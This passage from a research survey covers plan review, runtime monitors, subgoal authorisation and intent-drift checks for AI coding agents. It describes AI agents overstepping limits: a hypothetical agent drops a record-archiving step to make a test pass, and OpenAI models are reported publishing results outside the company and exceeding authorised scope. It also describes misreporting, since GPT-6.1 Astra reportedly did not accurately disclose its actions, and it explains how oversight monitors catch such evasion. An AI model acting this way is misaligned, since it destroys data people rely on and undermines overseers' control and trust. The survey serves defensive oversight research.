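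That authority can't grow as one agent delegates work to another. If C₁, C₂ and so on are the sets of permissions held along the chain of delegation, the last agent's effective authority is

C = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

with expired permissions removed. Suppose a developer may edit code and delete databases, the planning agent may edit code and run tests, and the agent that does the work may do all three. Only editing code is in every set. The reasoning plane can therefore refuse a plan that includes deleting a database, even though the developer could have deleted it personally.

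Besides letting a plan proceed, the check can pause the agent, escalate the decision to someone with more authority, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the proposal, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back earlier work. For instance, if a plan removes a write to the archive, a rule could escalate it to the retention officer. Rolling back after the job had run would be a poor substitute, because it depends on actions that reverse the damage, and no action can restore a record if no copy of it survives.

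Such a rule needs a plan detailed enough for a program to interpret. "Remove the archive copy" would trigger it, but "edit the cleanup job" might not. According to Tallam, most current agents also give outside software the least opportunity to intervene while they are forming a plan. An agent without a separate planning stage may have no written plan to check. Companies could run the check in Gemini CLI by attaching their own program to the tool call that ends plan mode.

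Tallam built and measured only the part that evaluates policies. It calculated delegated authority correctly in every trial and took less than ten microseconds per decision, so the rules can run quickly. The results don't show how many bad plans the rules would catch, and Tallam leaves a test of the full system with live agents for later work.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single check can establish that an agent's work is safe, because some of the necessary facts aren't available until later. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if needed. A check of the plan can reveal a missing water delivery, but only current sensor data can show that a room has closed for a medical procedure, and only monitoring during movement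 can keep the robot within its speed limit.

They give each of these three layers an assume-guarantee contract. If a stated assumption holds, the layer guarantees a property with some probability, and that property becomes the next layer's assumption. Let *U*, *O* and *F* be the events in which the plan, the surroundings and the physical execution satisfy their guarantees. The chance that all three do is

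P(U ∩ O ∩ F) = P(U) × P(O | U) × P(F | U ∩ O)

If only the three separate probabilities are known, the probability that all three layers succeed is at least P(U) + P(O) + P(F) − 2. Three layers that each succeed 95% of the time would therefore all succeed at least 85% of the time.

The plan layer could compare the cleanup job's steps with the request and the retention policy. A second check could find out how many connections the archive accepts that night, and a third could stop the deletions if copying fails. The argument applies slightly less well to coding agents than to robots, because a coding agent can read much of its surroundings before it plans.

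Bensalem and colleagues sketch a design in a position paper and list estimating the probabilities as an open problem. The probability for the plan layer may be especially hard to estimate, since that requires knowing how often plans match what people wanted.

Using a second language model as a critic is simpler. The critic receives the request, the plan and read access to the code, and returns objections for the agent or developer to address. It could notice that the job currently copies records and that the plan's list of effects doesn't mention that the copying will stop. *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* examined a plan-mode prompt that already included a related step, in which the agent was told to reread the important files and compare draft plans with the user's original request before writing the final version. However, the agent is then reviewing its own work and may repeat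 its mistake.

Ge tested judge models on single tool calls and attacks, so the results don't show how well a critic would find honest mistakes in a plan. But if a plan critic had the same false alarm rates as Ge's two-judge system, it would interrupt only between one in 53 and one in 15 sound plans, which is easier to tolerate than several wrongful blocks in every long run.

### The evidence that plan review helps

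The favourable claims come mainly from companies that sell the tools. In *Introducing Plan Mode*, Smith writes that most new features at Cursor begin with an agent's plan and that this has significantly improved the code. Anthropic teaches engineers that with a solid plan, the agent often completes the implementation in a single pass. Both companies see a great deal of agent-written code, so their experience is some evidence, but neither statement compares similar tasks with and without review.

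Plan approval is also used outside programming. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulcal, 2025) describes agent software deployed at the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California. The software writes a complete plan before calling any tool, and operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps. Actions that would change the control system need explicit human approval. The deployment shows that plan approval is practical in a demanding setting, but it doesn't by itself show how many errors operators catch.

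Abubakar and colleagues call the effect of plan files on outcomes the most pressing open question in their study. They suggest using the project that supplied most of their sample to compare how long pull requests took to merge, and how often developers later reversed the changes, with and without plan files. The comparison would account for the author and the size of the change. But developers probably write plans for their harder tasks, which could make planning look worse than it is. A saved plan also doesn't prove that anyone reviewed it.

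Two experiments described earlier indirectly support reviewing plans, though neither tested a person's approval of a written plan. Peng and colleagues' agents solved more tasks when given the list of files from a human solution. A reviewer might produce part of that gain by correcting a plan's list of files, but would have to know the right files. Li and colleagues found an advantage in asking questions before coding, which supports settling requirements early.

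Plan mode combines exploration, questions, a written plan and human review, and any of these could account for better code, so a controlled study would need to separate them. Researchers could give developers plans containing known errors, have some review the plans and others review only the finished diffs, and then compare how many errors each group caught and how long it took. They would also need to include sound plans, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error.

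### Objections to plan review

A plan that an agent writes before trying anything contains guesses, and strict read-only modes make this problem worse because some facts emerge only when code runs. Gemini CLI doesn't include the command line among its default planning tools, so an agent can't time the cleanup job or run its tests unless the user adds an exception. Claude Code lets the agent run commands to explore, and a model or person checks them in most sessions. This gives up some safety for better information. Neither approach will reliably reveal that the archive accepts only four connections. The best remedy is to label the plan's assumption about the connection limit as unverified, test it in the first step, and return to the reviewer if it is false, so that approving the plan at the start doesn't treat a guess as settled.

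Review also takes time. At 200 words a minute, the average plan in the open-source study would take about four minutes to read and the longest about 26, not including time to check claims against the code. That is too long for a spelling correction. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* advises planning first when a task is complex, ambiguous or hard to describe, and Anthropic suggests sending higher-risk plans to a technical lead or architect while engineers approve routine ones themselves. But the cleanup request looked routine, so sorting requests by difficulty would have missed it. A team should also consider what the plan touches, especially deletions, permissions and stored data.

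Developers can also trust a well-written plan too much. It may have tidy headings, correct file names and a convincing test but still rest on a false belief. The prompt described in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* may contribute to this by telling the agent to include only its recommended approach. A developer then wouldn't learn that the agent had considered faster copying before choosing to drop the copies. Anthropic's lesson advises engineers to ask which options Claude rejected, what the change could break and which step is riskiest. The same agent writes the answers, so the reviewer should check at least the most consequential one in the code. Trust matters more when approving the plan also turns off the prompts for later edits, because a few minutes of reading then replace many separate decisions.

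Some developers get similar control without a plan mode. The blog post on Claude Code describes a workflow in which the developer has the agent write questions, answers them in a text editor, and revises a shared file until the plan is satisfactory. This may encourage closer reading than an approval button does, but the agent can still start editing before the plan is ready unless the developer also restricts its permissions.

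None of this helps much if the reviewer shares the agent's false assumption. A developer who believes that the archive is obsolete could read "expired records no longer reach the archive" and approve it as an improvement. A critic model given the same request and the same outdated comment might also approve it. Reading the plan more carefully won't fix this, because the plan is accurate but doesn't contain the fact that would correct the assumption.

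The reviewer has to bring different knowledge. An institutional contract like the one Armesto and Kolb propose could bring in the retention officer, but only if somebody has written the rule down. If only the records manager knows about the duty, the records manager has to read the plan.

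## Keeping the work tied to the approved plan

Suppose the developer approves a sound plan for the cleanup job. Under this plan, the agent will copy many batches of records to the archive at once, delete each record only after its copy exists, run the tests and open a pull request. The agent writes the new copying code, but the timing test fails because the archive accepts only four connections at a time. After a few more attempts, the agent removes the copying step. The timing test then passes, and the agent opens its pull request. If someone merges it, the company will lose the records that the approved plan was supposed to protect.

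### Why an approved plan is only advice

The model usually receives a plan as text in its context, and the harness executes any permitted tool call, whether or not the plan includes it. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) calls such a plan "advisory" because the model chooses each action by reasoning over its current context, and nothing forces the action to match the plan.

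The plan's influence can also fade during a run. At the first step, the plan may be a large part of what the model reads. Forty steps later, the context also holds file contents, error messages and the model's earlier reasoning, and language models don't use all parts of a long context equally well. In the cleanup job, the latest messages are all about refused connections, and removing the copying step makes those errors disappear. Liu and colleagues suggest this "context window pressure" as a likely cause of departures from the plan, though they didn't isolate it from other causes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training one of them to remember better kept its behaviour aligned for longer. The company published no figures for this.

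Training can also lead a model to depart from the plan. For example, a model that has learned one way of fixing bugs may use it even when the plan specifies another.

### How to measure plan compliance

Liu and colleagues examined 21,120 trajectories from SWE-agent, an open-source harness, to see how closely agents follow the plans they receive. Four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) worked on real GitHub issues from SWE-bench Verified and from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose problems are less likely to have appeared in the models' training data.

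SWE-agent's standard plan for fixing a bug has four phases:

- **Navigation (N):** find and read the relevant code.
- **Reproduction (R):** write a test that fails because of the bug.
- **Patch (P):** edit the code to fix the bug.
- **Validation (V):** run that test and write new ones to check the fix.

A program labelled every action with its phase. It counted a new test as reproduction if the agent hadn't yet edited the application's code, and as validation afterwards. Running the project's existing tests counted as a separate activity outside the standard plan. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand without seeing the program's labels, and the three sets of labels agreed almost perfectly.

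The compliance score has three parts. Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan and *O* the set of phases that appear in the trajectory.

**Phase compliance** is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out at least once:

PPC = |Φ ∩ O| / |Φ|

**Order compliance** looks at when each planned phase first appears. It takes the largest group of phases whose first appearances are in the planned order, and divides the size of that group by the number of phases in the plan:

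POC = (phases in the planned order) / |Φ|

**Phase fidelity** falls when the agent does kinds of work that the plan doesn't mention:

PPF = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ O|

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

A score of 1 means the agent carried out all the planned phases, in order, and nothing else. The formula multiplies the parts, so a very low score on one lowers the total even if the others are perfect.

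Two faulty trajectories show how this works. In the first, the agent began writing tests to reproduce the bug at step 1, started looking for the relevant code only at step 5, edited the code at step 8 and began validation at step 10. In the planned order N, R, P, V, the phases first appear at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. At most three of these steps are in increasing order (1, 8 and 10), so order compliance is 3/4. All four phases appear and there are no others, so the total is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91.

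In the second trajectory, the agent read code for three steps, edited a file and submitted the result. Like the first agent, it didn't fix its bug. It skipped reproduction and validation, so phase compliance is 2/4. Order compliance is also 2/4, because a skipped phase can't be in the right place. There were no extra phases, so the total is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

The score can miss serious departures because it measures only which kinds of work an agent did, not what the work contained. The agent in the cleanup job could earn a perfect 1 by reading the code, writing a test that shows the job is slow, editing the file and testing its run time. Scoring the agent against the developer's own list of steps might not help, because the formula counts only the first appearance of each step, and the agent did write the new copying code before it removed the copying altogether.

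Sensible precautions can also lower the score. For example, an agent that follows all four phases and also runs the project's existing tests has a phase fidelity of 4/5 and a total of about 0.93.

### What the compliance study found

Devstral-small nearly always carried out the standard plan's phases in order but often added work of its own. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing but left phases out or changed their order. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction, and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least of the four models.

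With the standard plan, successful runs were significantly more compliant than failed runs for only two models, Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032). DeepSeek-V3 showed a weak tendency in the same direction (p = 0.60). For GPT-5 mini, failed runs tended to be more compliant, though this could easily be chance (p = 0.285). That model often skipped reproduction on easy issues and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, where it was also more likely to fail. Comparing successful and failed runs therefore partly measures how difficult the issues were.

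Changing the plan is a better test, because the researchers decided which plan each run received. They compared eight settings on 497 issues from SWE-bench Verified:

| Setting | Instructions to the agent | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard plan | Navigate, reproduce, patch, validate | Baseline |
| No plan | Fix the issue | Fell for all four models |
| Without reproduction | Navigate, patch, validate | Fell for all four |
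| Without validation | Navigate, reproduce, patch | Fell sharply for GPT-5 mini, slightly for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added | Standard plan, plus the project's own tests at the start and end | Fell, but only a little for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini |
| Summary added | Standard plan, then a summary of the changes | Little change except for DeepSeek-R1, which fell sharply |
| New order | Navigate, patch, reproduce, validate | Fell moderately for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini |
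| Reminders | Standard plan, repeated every five steps | Rose for all four |

DeepSeek-R1 performed much worse without a plan, even though it had followed the standard plan least. Liu and colleagues infer that a plan can help guide an agent's reasoning even when the agent follows it poorly.

They also conclude that an incomplete plan can do more harm than no plan. Without a plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often wrote tests to reproduce the bug. They did so less consistently when the plan listed the other phases but omitted that one. If the same is true of plans that people approve, a plan that lists several tests but omits the archive could make an agent less likely to test the archive than having no list would.

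This conclusion doesn't hold equally for every model. DeepSeek-V3 lost little when the plan omitted validation, which it tended to skip anyway. DeepSeek-R1's large losses are hard to interpret because changes to the prompt often made it produce malformed tool calls. This happened in 349 runs without the reproduction phase and 413 runs with the added summary. Those runs ended because the harness couldn't execute the calls, so they are weak evidence of the plan's quality.

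The reminders are the easiest remedy in the study to apply. All four models fixed more issues with them, but only DeepSeek-V3's compliance score improved, while the others stayed about the same. The benefit to those three models must have come from something the compliance score doesn't measure. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reminders stopped agents from wandering into side tasks, such as exploring unrelated folders. In the cleanup job, a reminder would repeat "delete each record only after its copy exists" to the model among the messages about refused connections.

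Compliance was on average 13% lower on SWE-bench Pro. The DeepSeek models in particular spent most of their effort on searching and editing, often without reaching validation. But the four models solved almost none of the benchmark's 266 Python problems, so the comparison covers only the 31 that at least one model had solved with the standard plan. This sample is small, and selecting it this way favours the standard plan.

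The study has two larger limits. First, the harness supplied a generic repair routine as the plan, and no user had read or approved it for a particular task. An agent might follow a specific condition such as "keep the archive" more carefully than a general instruction to validate its work, or might stop following it sooner because it appears only once. Second, the models tested are much less capable than today's strongest.

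Stronger models still have this problem. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a model built for long tasks had acted against its instructions during internal use, including by publishing results outside the company. OpenAI said it had paused access to the model until it had added safeguards. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in September the company shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in tests tended to go beyond its authorised scope without checking back.

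### When an agent should leave the plan

An agent that never departs from its plan will also carry out the bad parts. In the compliance study, every model solved some issues without a plan after failing to solve them with the standard plan: 34 for GPT-5 mini, 28 for Devstral-small, 23 for DeepSeek-V3 and 11 for DeepSeek-R1. Much of this was luck, since the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Counting only the issues that had failed in all three runs with the standard plan, the numbers fell to 4, 16, 4 and 7, respectively.

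In the remaining cases, the standard plan told the agent to write a test that reproduced the bug, and the agent wrote a faulty one. It then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test and never succeeded. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The agent following the plan would have done better to abandon the faulty test, even though the plan called for one. However, the models may have succeeded without the plan because they had seen the correct patches during training.

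Some agents also ignored an instruction in the plan. When the plan put patching the code before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small usually reproduced the bug first anyway. This lowered its compliance score, even though the standard plan also puts reproducing the bug first. Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance as a signal of how a run is going, and warn against training agents to maximise it.

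In the cleanup job, an agent would depart from the approved plan by reducing the number of connections to four or by removing the copying. A control that only counts departures would treat these changes alike, even though the first adapts the plan to a fact that nobody had checked and the second removes the condition that made the plan acceptable.

### Advice while the agent works

One approach is to watch for problems during the run and advise the agent before it goes further. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, a system the researchers built on SWE-agent to do this. LivePlan detects problems with fixed rules and can use a second language model to suggest remedies. They separate the two steps because, they argue, a model asked to both diagnose a run and give advice tends to find a problem even when there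 isn't one.

LivePlan handles each step as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action, and LivePlan provisionally adds it to a record of the run.
2. LivePlan applies its rules to the updated record. If none of them detects a problem, the harness executes the action.
3. If a rule does detect a problem, LivePlan selects a prepared message. If at least five steps have passed since it last consulted the advisor model, it asks for specific advice on the next step and uses that instead.
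4. If the problem is serious, LivePlan discards the proposed action and gives the agent the advice. After five refusals in a row, it lets the action through.
5. If the problem is milder, LivePlan lets the action run and adds the advice to the context for the next step.

The rules cover ten faults in how the agent works, which the researchers call "behavioral drifts". These faults can occur even when the finished change matches its purpose. The serious ones are editing code before locating the bug, finishing without a patch, submitting an untested patch, and looping in either reasoning or actions. The milder ones are repeating an earlier action and spending more than seven steps in a row on one phase. The researchers based the seven-step limit on ordinary runs, where the longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.64 steps in successful runs and 7.61 in failed ones.

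They compared LivePlan with three other ways of intervening. SAGE, an earlier method, gives a completed run to the advisor, which writes a new plan for a second attempt. Another version used LivePlan's rules with only the prepared messages. The last dropped the rules and consulted the advisor every five steps. The table shows the percentage of Python problems that agents solved on SWE-bench Pro:

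| Model | No intervention | New plan (SAGE) | Prepared messages | Advisor every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8 | 18.8 | 25.0 | 28.8 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2 | 18.2 | 18.9 | 26.1 | 28.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5 | 50.4 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 58.0 |

On SWE-bench Verified, LivePlan improved the three models' success rates by 5.0 to 11.2 percentage points. The average gain across both benchmarks was 9.9 points, at an extra cost of about $0.08 per problem.

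LivePlan also did less damage to runs that would have succeeded anyway. With LivePlan, the three models failed on 2, 2 and 7 SWE-bench Pro problems that they had solved without it, compared with 16, 11 and 17 with an advisor every five steps and 26, 12 and 22 with SAGE. In one case, SAGE's new plan called for adding code to a file that didn't exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and never produced a patch, although it had solved the problem on its first attempt. A revised plan can be worse than the original, and a detailed one may be especially harmful if the agent trusts it.

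Part of LivePlan's advantage may come from its advisor, which was a stronger model than the one doing the work. For example, GPT-5.2-Codex advised DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper doesn't report how many problems the advisors could have solved alone. But the version that consulted the advisor every five steps used the same models and did worse, so the timing of the advice seems to matter too.

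Chance may also account for some of the gain. When Liu and colleagues kept only the SWE-bench Pro problems on which two ordinary runs had given the same result, LivePlan's advantage shrank to 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4 points, though it still did better than every alternative. The excluded problems included borderline ones on which advice could have made the difference, so luck doesn't necessarily explain the whole drop.

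The advisor also brought the runs closer to the standard plan. With it, the share of completed runs containing at least one serious problem fell from 55.6% to 34.4% on SWE-bench Pro and from 40.3% to 13.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Agents sometimes did more work outside the plan because the advisor had suggested useful steps, such as running the project's existing tests.

LivePlan might not protect the cleanup job. If the agent kept rewriting the copying code, the rule about long stretches in one phase would eventually bring in the advisor. The advisor receives the task description, the recent steps, any previous advice and the prepared message, but not the plan the developer approved. If the description requires a copy of every deleted record, the advisor might well suggest using four connections. But if the agent removed the copying after the first failed test, no rule would apply, because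 the agent had located the code, edited it and tested the result. The rules are configurable, so a team could add one about the archive.

### Authorising new subgoals against the original task

When the timing test fails, the agent adopts a new subgoal of making the test pass. It can pursue this subgoal using only tool calls that an action check would allow. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) therefore proposes that an agent should need permission before adopting such a subgoal.

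The person responsible for the task first approves a "root task contract". This is a structured record of the sequences of actions the agent may take, the states it must never bring about, the resources it may use, the duties it still has to fulfil, and the conditions that must hold at the end. Whenever the agent wants to create, replace or delegate a subgoal, it must describe the change in the same structured terms. The agent's explanation in ordinary language has no effect on the decision. A checker outside the model then works through these steps:

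1. **Deny** the change if the subgoal doesn't belong to this task or the request is malformed.
2. Return **Reauthorize** if the policy, the plan or a relevant part of the system has changed since the agent prepared the request.
3. List every order in which the proposed steps and the remaining work could happen, and every state they could lead to.
4. **Deny** the change if any of these sequences goes beyond what the parent goal and the contract permit, or reaches a forbidden state.
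5. **Deny** it if the subgoal uses resources its parent doesn't have, or drops a duty that the agent hasn't fulfilled.
6. **Deny** it if the agent could finish the subgoal and the remaining work without achieving the parent goal.
7. Otherwise, **allow** it.

If the checker lacks the information to decide, it returns **Indeterminate**, which also blocks the work. The checker examines each protected action again just before it runs, so allowing a subgoal doesn't automatically allow every action under it.

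The rule about sequences in step 4 is

K_new ⊆ K_parent ∩ t⁻¹L

where *K_new* is the set of action sequences that could follow if the agent adopts the subgoal, and *K_parent* is the set that its parent goal allows. *L* contains all the sequences that the contract permits, *t* is what the agent has already done, and *t⁻¹L* is what the contract still allows after *t*. A new subgoal can therefore narrow the agent's options but never widen them.

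In Zhu and Wang's example, an agent is diagnosing a failed deployment. Its contract permits it to select an unreviewed version of the software, record a review of that version, and direct live traffic to it, but forbids sending live traffic to a version that is still unreviewed. Suppose the agent selects an unreviewed version and then changes its goal to "production responds", leaving out the review. A list of permitted actions would still let the agent redirect traffic, but the checker would reject the new goal before the agent could do so.

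To test the design, Zhu and Wang wrote 48 pairs of cases. In each pair, one version stayed within the approved task and the other went beyond it. All six controls they compared let the 48 legitimate versions finish, but they differed widely on the other 48:

| Control | Stopped in time | Reached a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | 4 | 33 |
| Permitted actions and resources for each goal | 9 | 33 |
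| Stated purpose of each step | 9 | 33 |
| Check of the final state | 4 | 33, all detected afterwards |
| Check of the full history and all proposed steps | 37 | 0 |
| Subgoal authorisation | 48 | 0 |

The full-history check is the most useful comparison, since it also considers whole sequences of actions. None of the 11 cases it let through reached a forbidden state. Five used resources outside the task's scope, five relied on outdated permission, and one combined several subgoals without the required evidence. In the full design, the checker denied 43 of the 48 cases and required reauthorisation for the other five. It typically assessed a new subgoal in less than a tenth of a millisecond.

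These perfect scores show that the software applies its rules correctly on cases its designers wrote, but not how often the rules would stop a real agent from going wrong. No live model proposed any of the subgoals, and the 48 pairs contain only 25 distinct structures. Half of the pairs use task outlines from public benchmarks, but the researchers wrote the overreaching steps.

The exhaustive search in step 3 also limits task size. If an agent combines two independent subgoals of five actions each, it can interleave them in 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 ways. With three such subgoals, there are 756,756 possible orderings. The test software stops at 4,096 orderings and returns Indeterminate. Fixing the order of some actions in advance reduces the number, but a large programming task would probably need a different method.

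For the cleanup job, the contract could require a run time under an hour and an archive copy of every deleted record. A proposal to replace the agent's goal with "the timing test passes" would then fail at step 6, because the agent could achieve that goal without keeping the copies. This check works only if the agent submits the new subgoal. It might instead keep the approved goal of speeding up the copying and delete the copying step in an ordinary edit to a file it is allowed to change. The contract would still prevent the agent from closing the task until a test of the finished change showed that every deleted record had an archive copy.

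LivePlan has improved the work of live models and needs no contract, but it has no built-in rule to protect the archive. Subgoal authorisation can make protecting the archive a condition of the task, but nobody has yet shown that a live coding agent can work productively under such a contract.

### When a changed plan needs new approval

In a third approach, the agent checks with the person who approved the plan before making any material change. Checking every small change would interrupt that person too often, so the harness or the agent needs a rule for deciding which changes are material.

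In Zhu and Wang's design, the checker can decide alone if the agent replaces one method with another under the same contract. If the agent wants to change the contract, the responsible person has to approve a new one, and the work restarts under it. Permissions also lapse when the policy or the system changes in a relevant way. The software then suspends the work until the checker has examined it again under the new conditions. This check doesn't necessarily involve a person.

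The failed timing test shows where the line would fall. Suppose the old job copied records over a single connection, taking 140 minutes. Four connections would reduce this to 35 minutes at best. With 40 minutes for deletion, the job would take 75 minutes, which is still too long. The agent could then consider three changes:

- It could delete finished batches while later ones are still copying, which might bring the total to a little over 40 minutes. Every deleted record would still have a copy, so only the method changes. The agent should report that the plan's assumption about connections was wrong, but the contract allows the change.
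- It could leave the job at 75 minutes. This changes the time limit in the stated task, so the developer has to agree.
- It could remove the copying. This changes what happens to the company's records, so it needs approval from someone with authority over record retention, who would refuse.

The weak point is the agent's own judgement about when to ask, which the reports about GPT-6.1 Astra make harder to rely on. According to Rai, the model exceeded its scope and didn't always accurately disclose what it had done. It had also become better at finishing difficult tasks, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI finds it hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles (a refused connection would be one).

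It is therefore safer for software outside the model to decide when the agent should stop and ask. A harness could save the approved plan and pause the agent when it edits a file the plan doesn't list or deletes code the plan requires it to keep. The first rule would miss the change to the cleanup job, because the plan lists that file. The second would catch it if the plan describes the copying step clearly enough for a program to find it in the code.

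After its problems with the long-running model, OpenAI took a broader approach and added a monitor that checks the whole trajectory for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and says that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and that those they missed were of low severity. It gives no detection rate or false alarm rate. Zhu and Wang did not include people in their experiments, so there is little evidence on how often a person who receives such an alert would recognise and reject a bad change.

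## Checking the finished change against the original purpose

Suppose the cleanup job reaches review with the copying step removed. The mistake does no harm until somebody merges the change. But the tests pass without covering the archive, and the short diff doesn't show what the copying was for, so a reviewer who relies on the tests and the diff will probably approve the change.

### How much passing tests can hide

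Sun and colleagues altered five documented behaviours in each of 100 software projects to build 500 changes that existing tests would miss. A change qualified only if the project's existing tests passed before and after it, while a new test written for that behaviour went from passing to failing. One example replaces an exact comparison of answers with a looser comparison of meaning, which changes what every reported score measures. Because they chose only changes that the existing tests missed, the 500 cases don't show how common the problem is in ordinary work.

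Comparing the code with its documentation reveals some of these changes. In a test of eight language models on this task, scores for understanding what had changed ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. The documentation in this test was complete, whereas the cleanup request doesn't mention the archive.

A second test is closer to the cleanup job. Sun and colleagues removed 484 conditions from project documents, left the code unchanged, and asked models which important behaviours the documents no longer mentioned. The best model scored 0.49 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed conditions and wrong answers. The archive copy is such a behaviour, so a good model has a reasonable chance of finding it. But the model has to read the old version of the job, because the new one no longer contains the copying step.

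### Translating the change back into plain language

Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, describe a system at Meta that compares finished changes with what the developer seems to have wanted. It works in three steps:

1. **Infer the intent.** A model reads the developer's conversation with the agent, the title, summary and test plan of the change, any plan the agent wrote, and linked tasks or requirement documents. From these it lists the developer's goals. It doesn't see the code, since goals inferred from the code would tend to match the code.
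2. **Translate the diff back.** An agent turns the diff into a numbered list of what changed. It doesn't see the summary, the test plan or the trajectory, so it can't simply repeat the coding agent's description of its own work.
3. **Score the difference.** Another model compares the two lists and gives a score from 0 to 100. The score rises when the change leaves a goal unmet or only partly met, and when it includes unrequested changes that are risky or clearly out of scope. A harmless extra, such as a check for a missing value, costs nothing.

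For the cleanup job, the first list might contain only "make the nightly job finish in under an hour". The second would contain something like "stop copying expired records to the archive before deleting them". The change meets the goal, but the scoring rules put severe unrequested changes, such as deleted functionality, in the worst band. Back-translation could therefore catch the missing archive step even though nobody had mentioned the archive or written a test for it.

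To measure accuracy, people scored 118 diffs by the same rules as the program:

| Score | Band | Meaning | Diffs on which the program chose the same band as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Perfect alignment | All goals met, no harmful unrequested changes | 20 of 24 |
| 11–25 | Minor drift | All goals met, trivial deviations | 14 of 18 |
| 26–50 | Moderate drift | Some goals only partly met, or noticeable harmful changes | 7 of 20 |
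| 51–75 | Significant drift | Only some goals met, or substantial changes that add risk | 9 of 25 |
| 76–100 | Major drift | No goals met, or severe changes such as deleted functionality | 26 of 31 |

The program agreed with people on 76 of the 118 diffs, or 64%. When it disagreed, it was usually off by only one band, and a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large errors most was 0.907. Agreement was much lower in the two middle bands, at 16 of 45 diffs. A team that wanted extra review for every diff rated "significant drift" or worse would often get the wrong answer near that threshold. The researchers chose the sample so that every band was well represented. Severe drift is presumably rarer in daily work, so the share of alarms that are correct could be quite different there.

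### Results in use

Meta introduced the system in stages in spring 2026. To test whether the scores changed developers' behaviour, Maddila and colleagues examined 193 cases in which a developer revised a change that had scored above 25. The average score fell by 11.82 points after the revision. Part of that fall is probably an artefact, since some of the first scores were too high by chance and would have fallen at the next measurement anyway.

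The comparison between developers avoids this problem. The 94 who could see the score reduced it by 5.76 points more than the 99 who couldn't. This is weak evidence, though. The reported p-value of 0.026 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would double it to about 0.05. The developers also chose whether to use the interface that displayed the scores, so those who used it may have been more careful to begin with.

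Meta then let some developers merge changes without another person reviewing them. A change qualifies if its drift score is low and a separate tool, which looks for the parts of a diff most in need of scrutiny, flags nothing. The developer must also attest that the change is correct. Maddila and colleagues report that nobody has traced a defect to these changes since the launch. But developers later reversed 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. The researchers consider this acceptable for an early system. They don't report how many changes took this route, so the difference could be due to chance, but I would expect changes that had passed two extra checks to be reversed less often than ordinary ones.

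The scrutiny tool is also a weak filter. On 208 diffs in which reviewers had found a real problem, it signalled that something needed a comment in 58% of cases, and one of its top five findings pointed to the right place in only about 10%. No defects have been traced, but that depends on somebody noticing them, and a missing archive might go unnoticed until the next audit.

### When the intent is also a guess

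Meta's score measures how far a change is from an inferred intent, which can differ from the original purpose. To test the first step, a member of the research team wrote the "true" intents from the same conversations and documents that the model later read. The model matched these intents well, with an F1 score of 0.86 on 121 diffs (F1 combines the share of true goals the model found with the share of its answers that were right). But if the request left something out, the researcher and the model would probably both miss it.

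Feedback from developers partly answers this objection, since 101 of 112 reactions to the inferred intents were favourable. But a developer would immediately approve "make the nightly job finish in under an hour" because it is exactly what they asked for.

The step that translates the diff does not use the agent's summary, but the step that infers the intent uses both the summary and the agent's plan. If the agent titled its change "Remove redundant disk operations", that phrase could become one of the developer's goals. Removing the copying step would then count as requested work, and the score might fall from the worst band to the best. A team could avoid this by inferring the intent only from text that people wrote, or by using acceptance criteria that somebody approved before the work began.

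### Links from criteria to code and tests

Traceability links can also start from approved criteria. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes software that records and checks these links with ordinary code instead of a language model's judgment. When a person approves the specification, the software stores its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. If an agent later weakened a criterion to match its code, the specification would no longer match the stored hash.

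While it works, the agent runs a command that records which file it changed for which criterion. Before the merge, one check looks for criteria that lack code or tests. Another lists every file changed since the work began and flags any that the agent didn't link to a criterion, which may be a sign of unrequested work.

Madatha tried this on one project, a task-management service with 26 acceptance criteria. At the final check, criterion 18 had code but no recorded test, so the software blocked the merge. A later audit added the missing link, after which all 26 criteria had both code and a recorded test. This shows that the block works, but a single project with no comparison can't show that the method leads to better software, and Madatha doesn't claim that it does.

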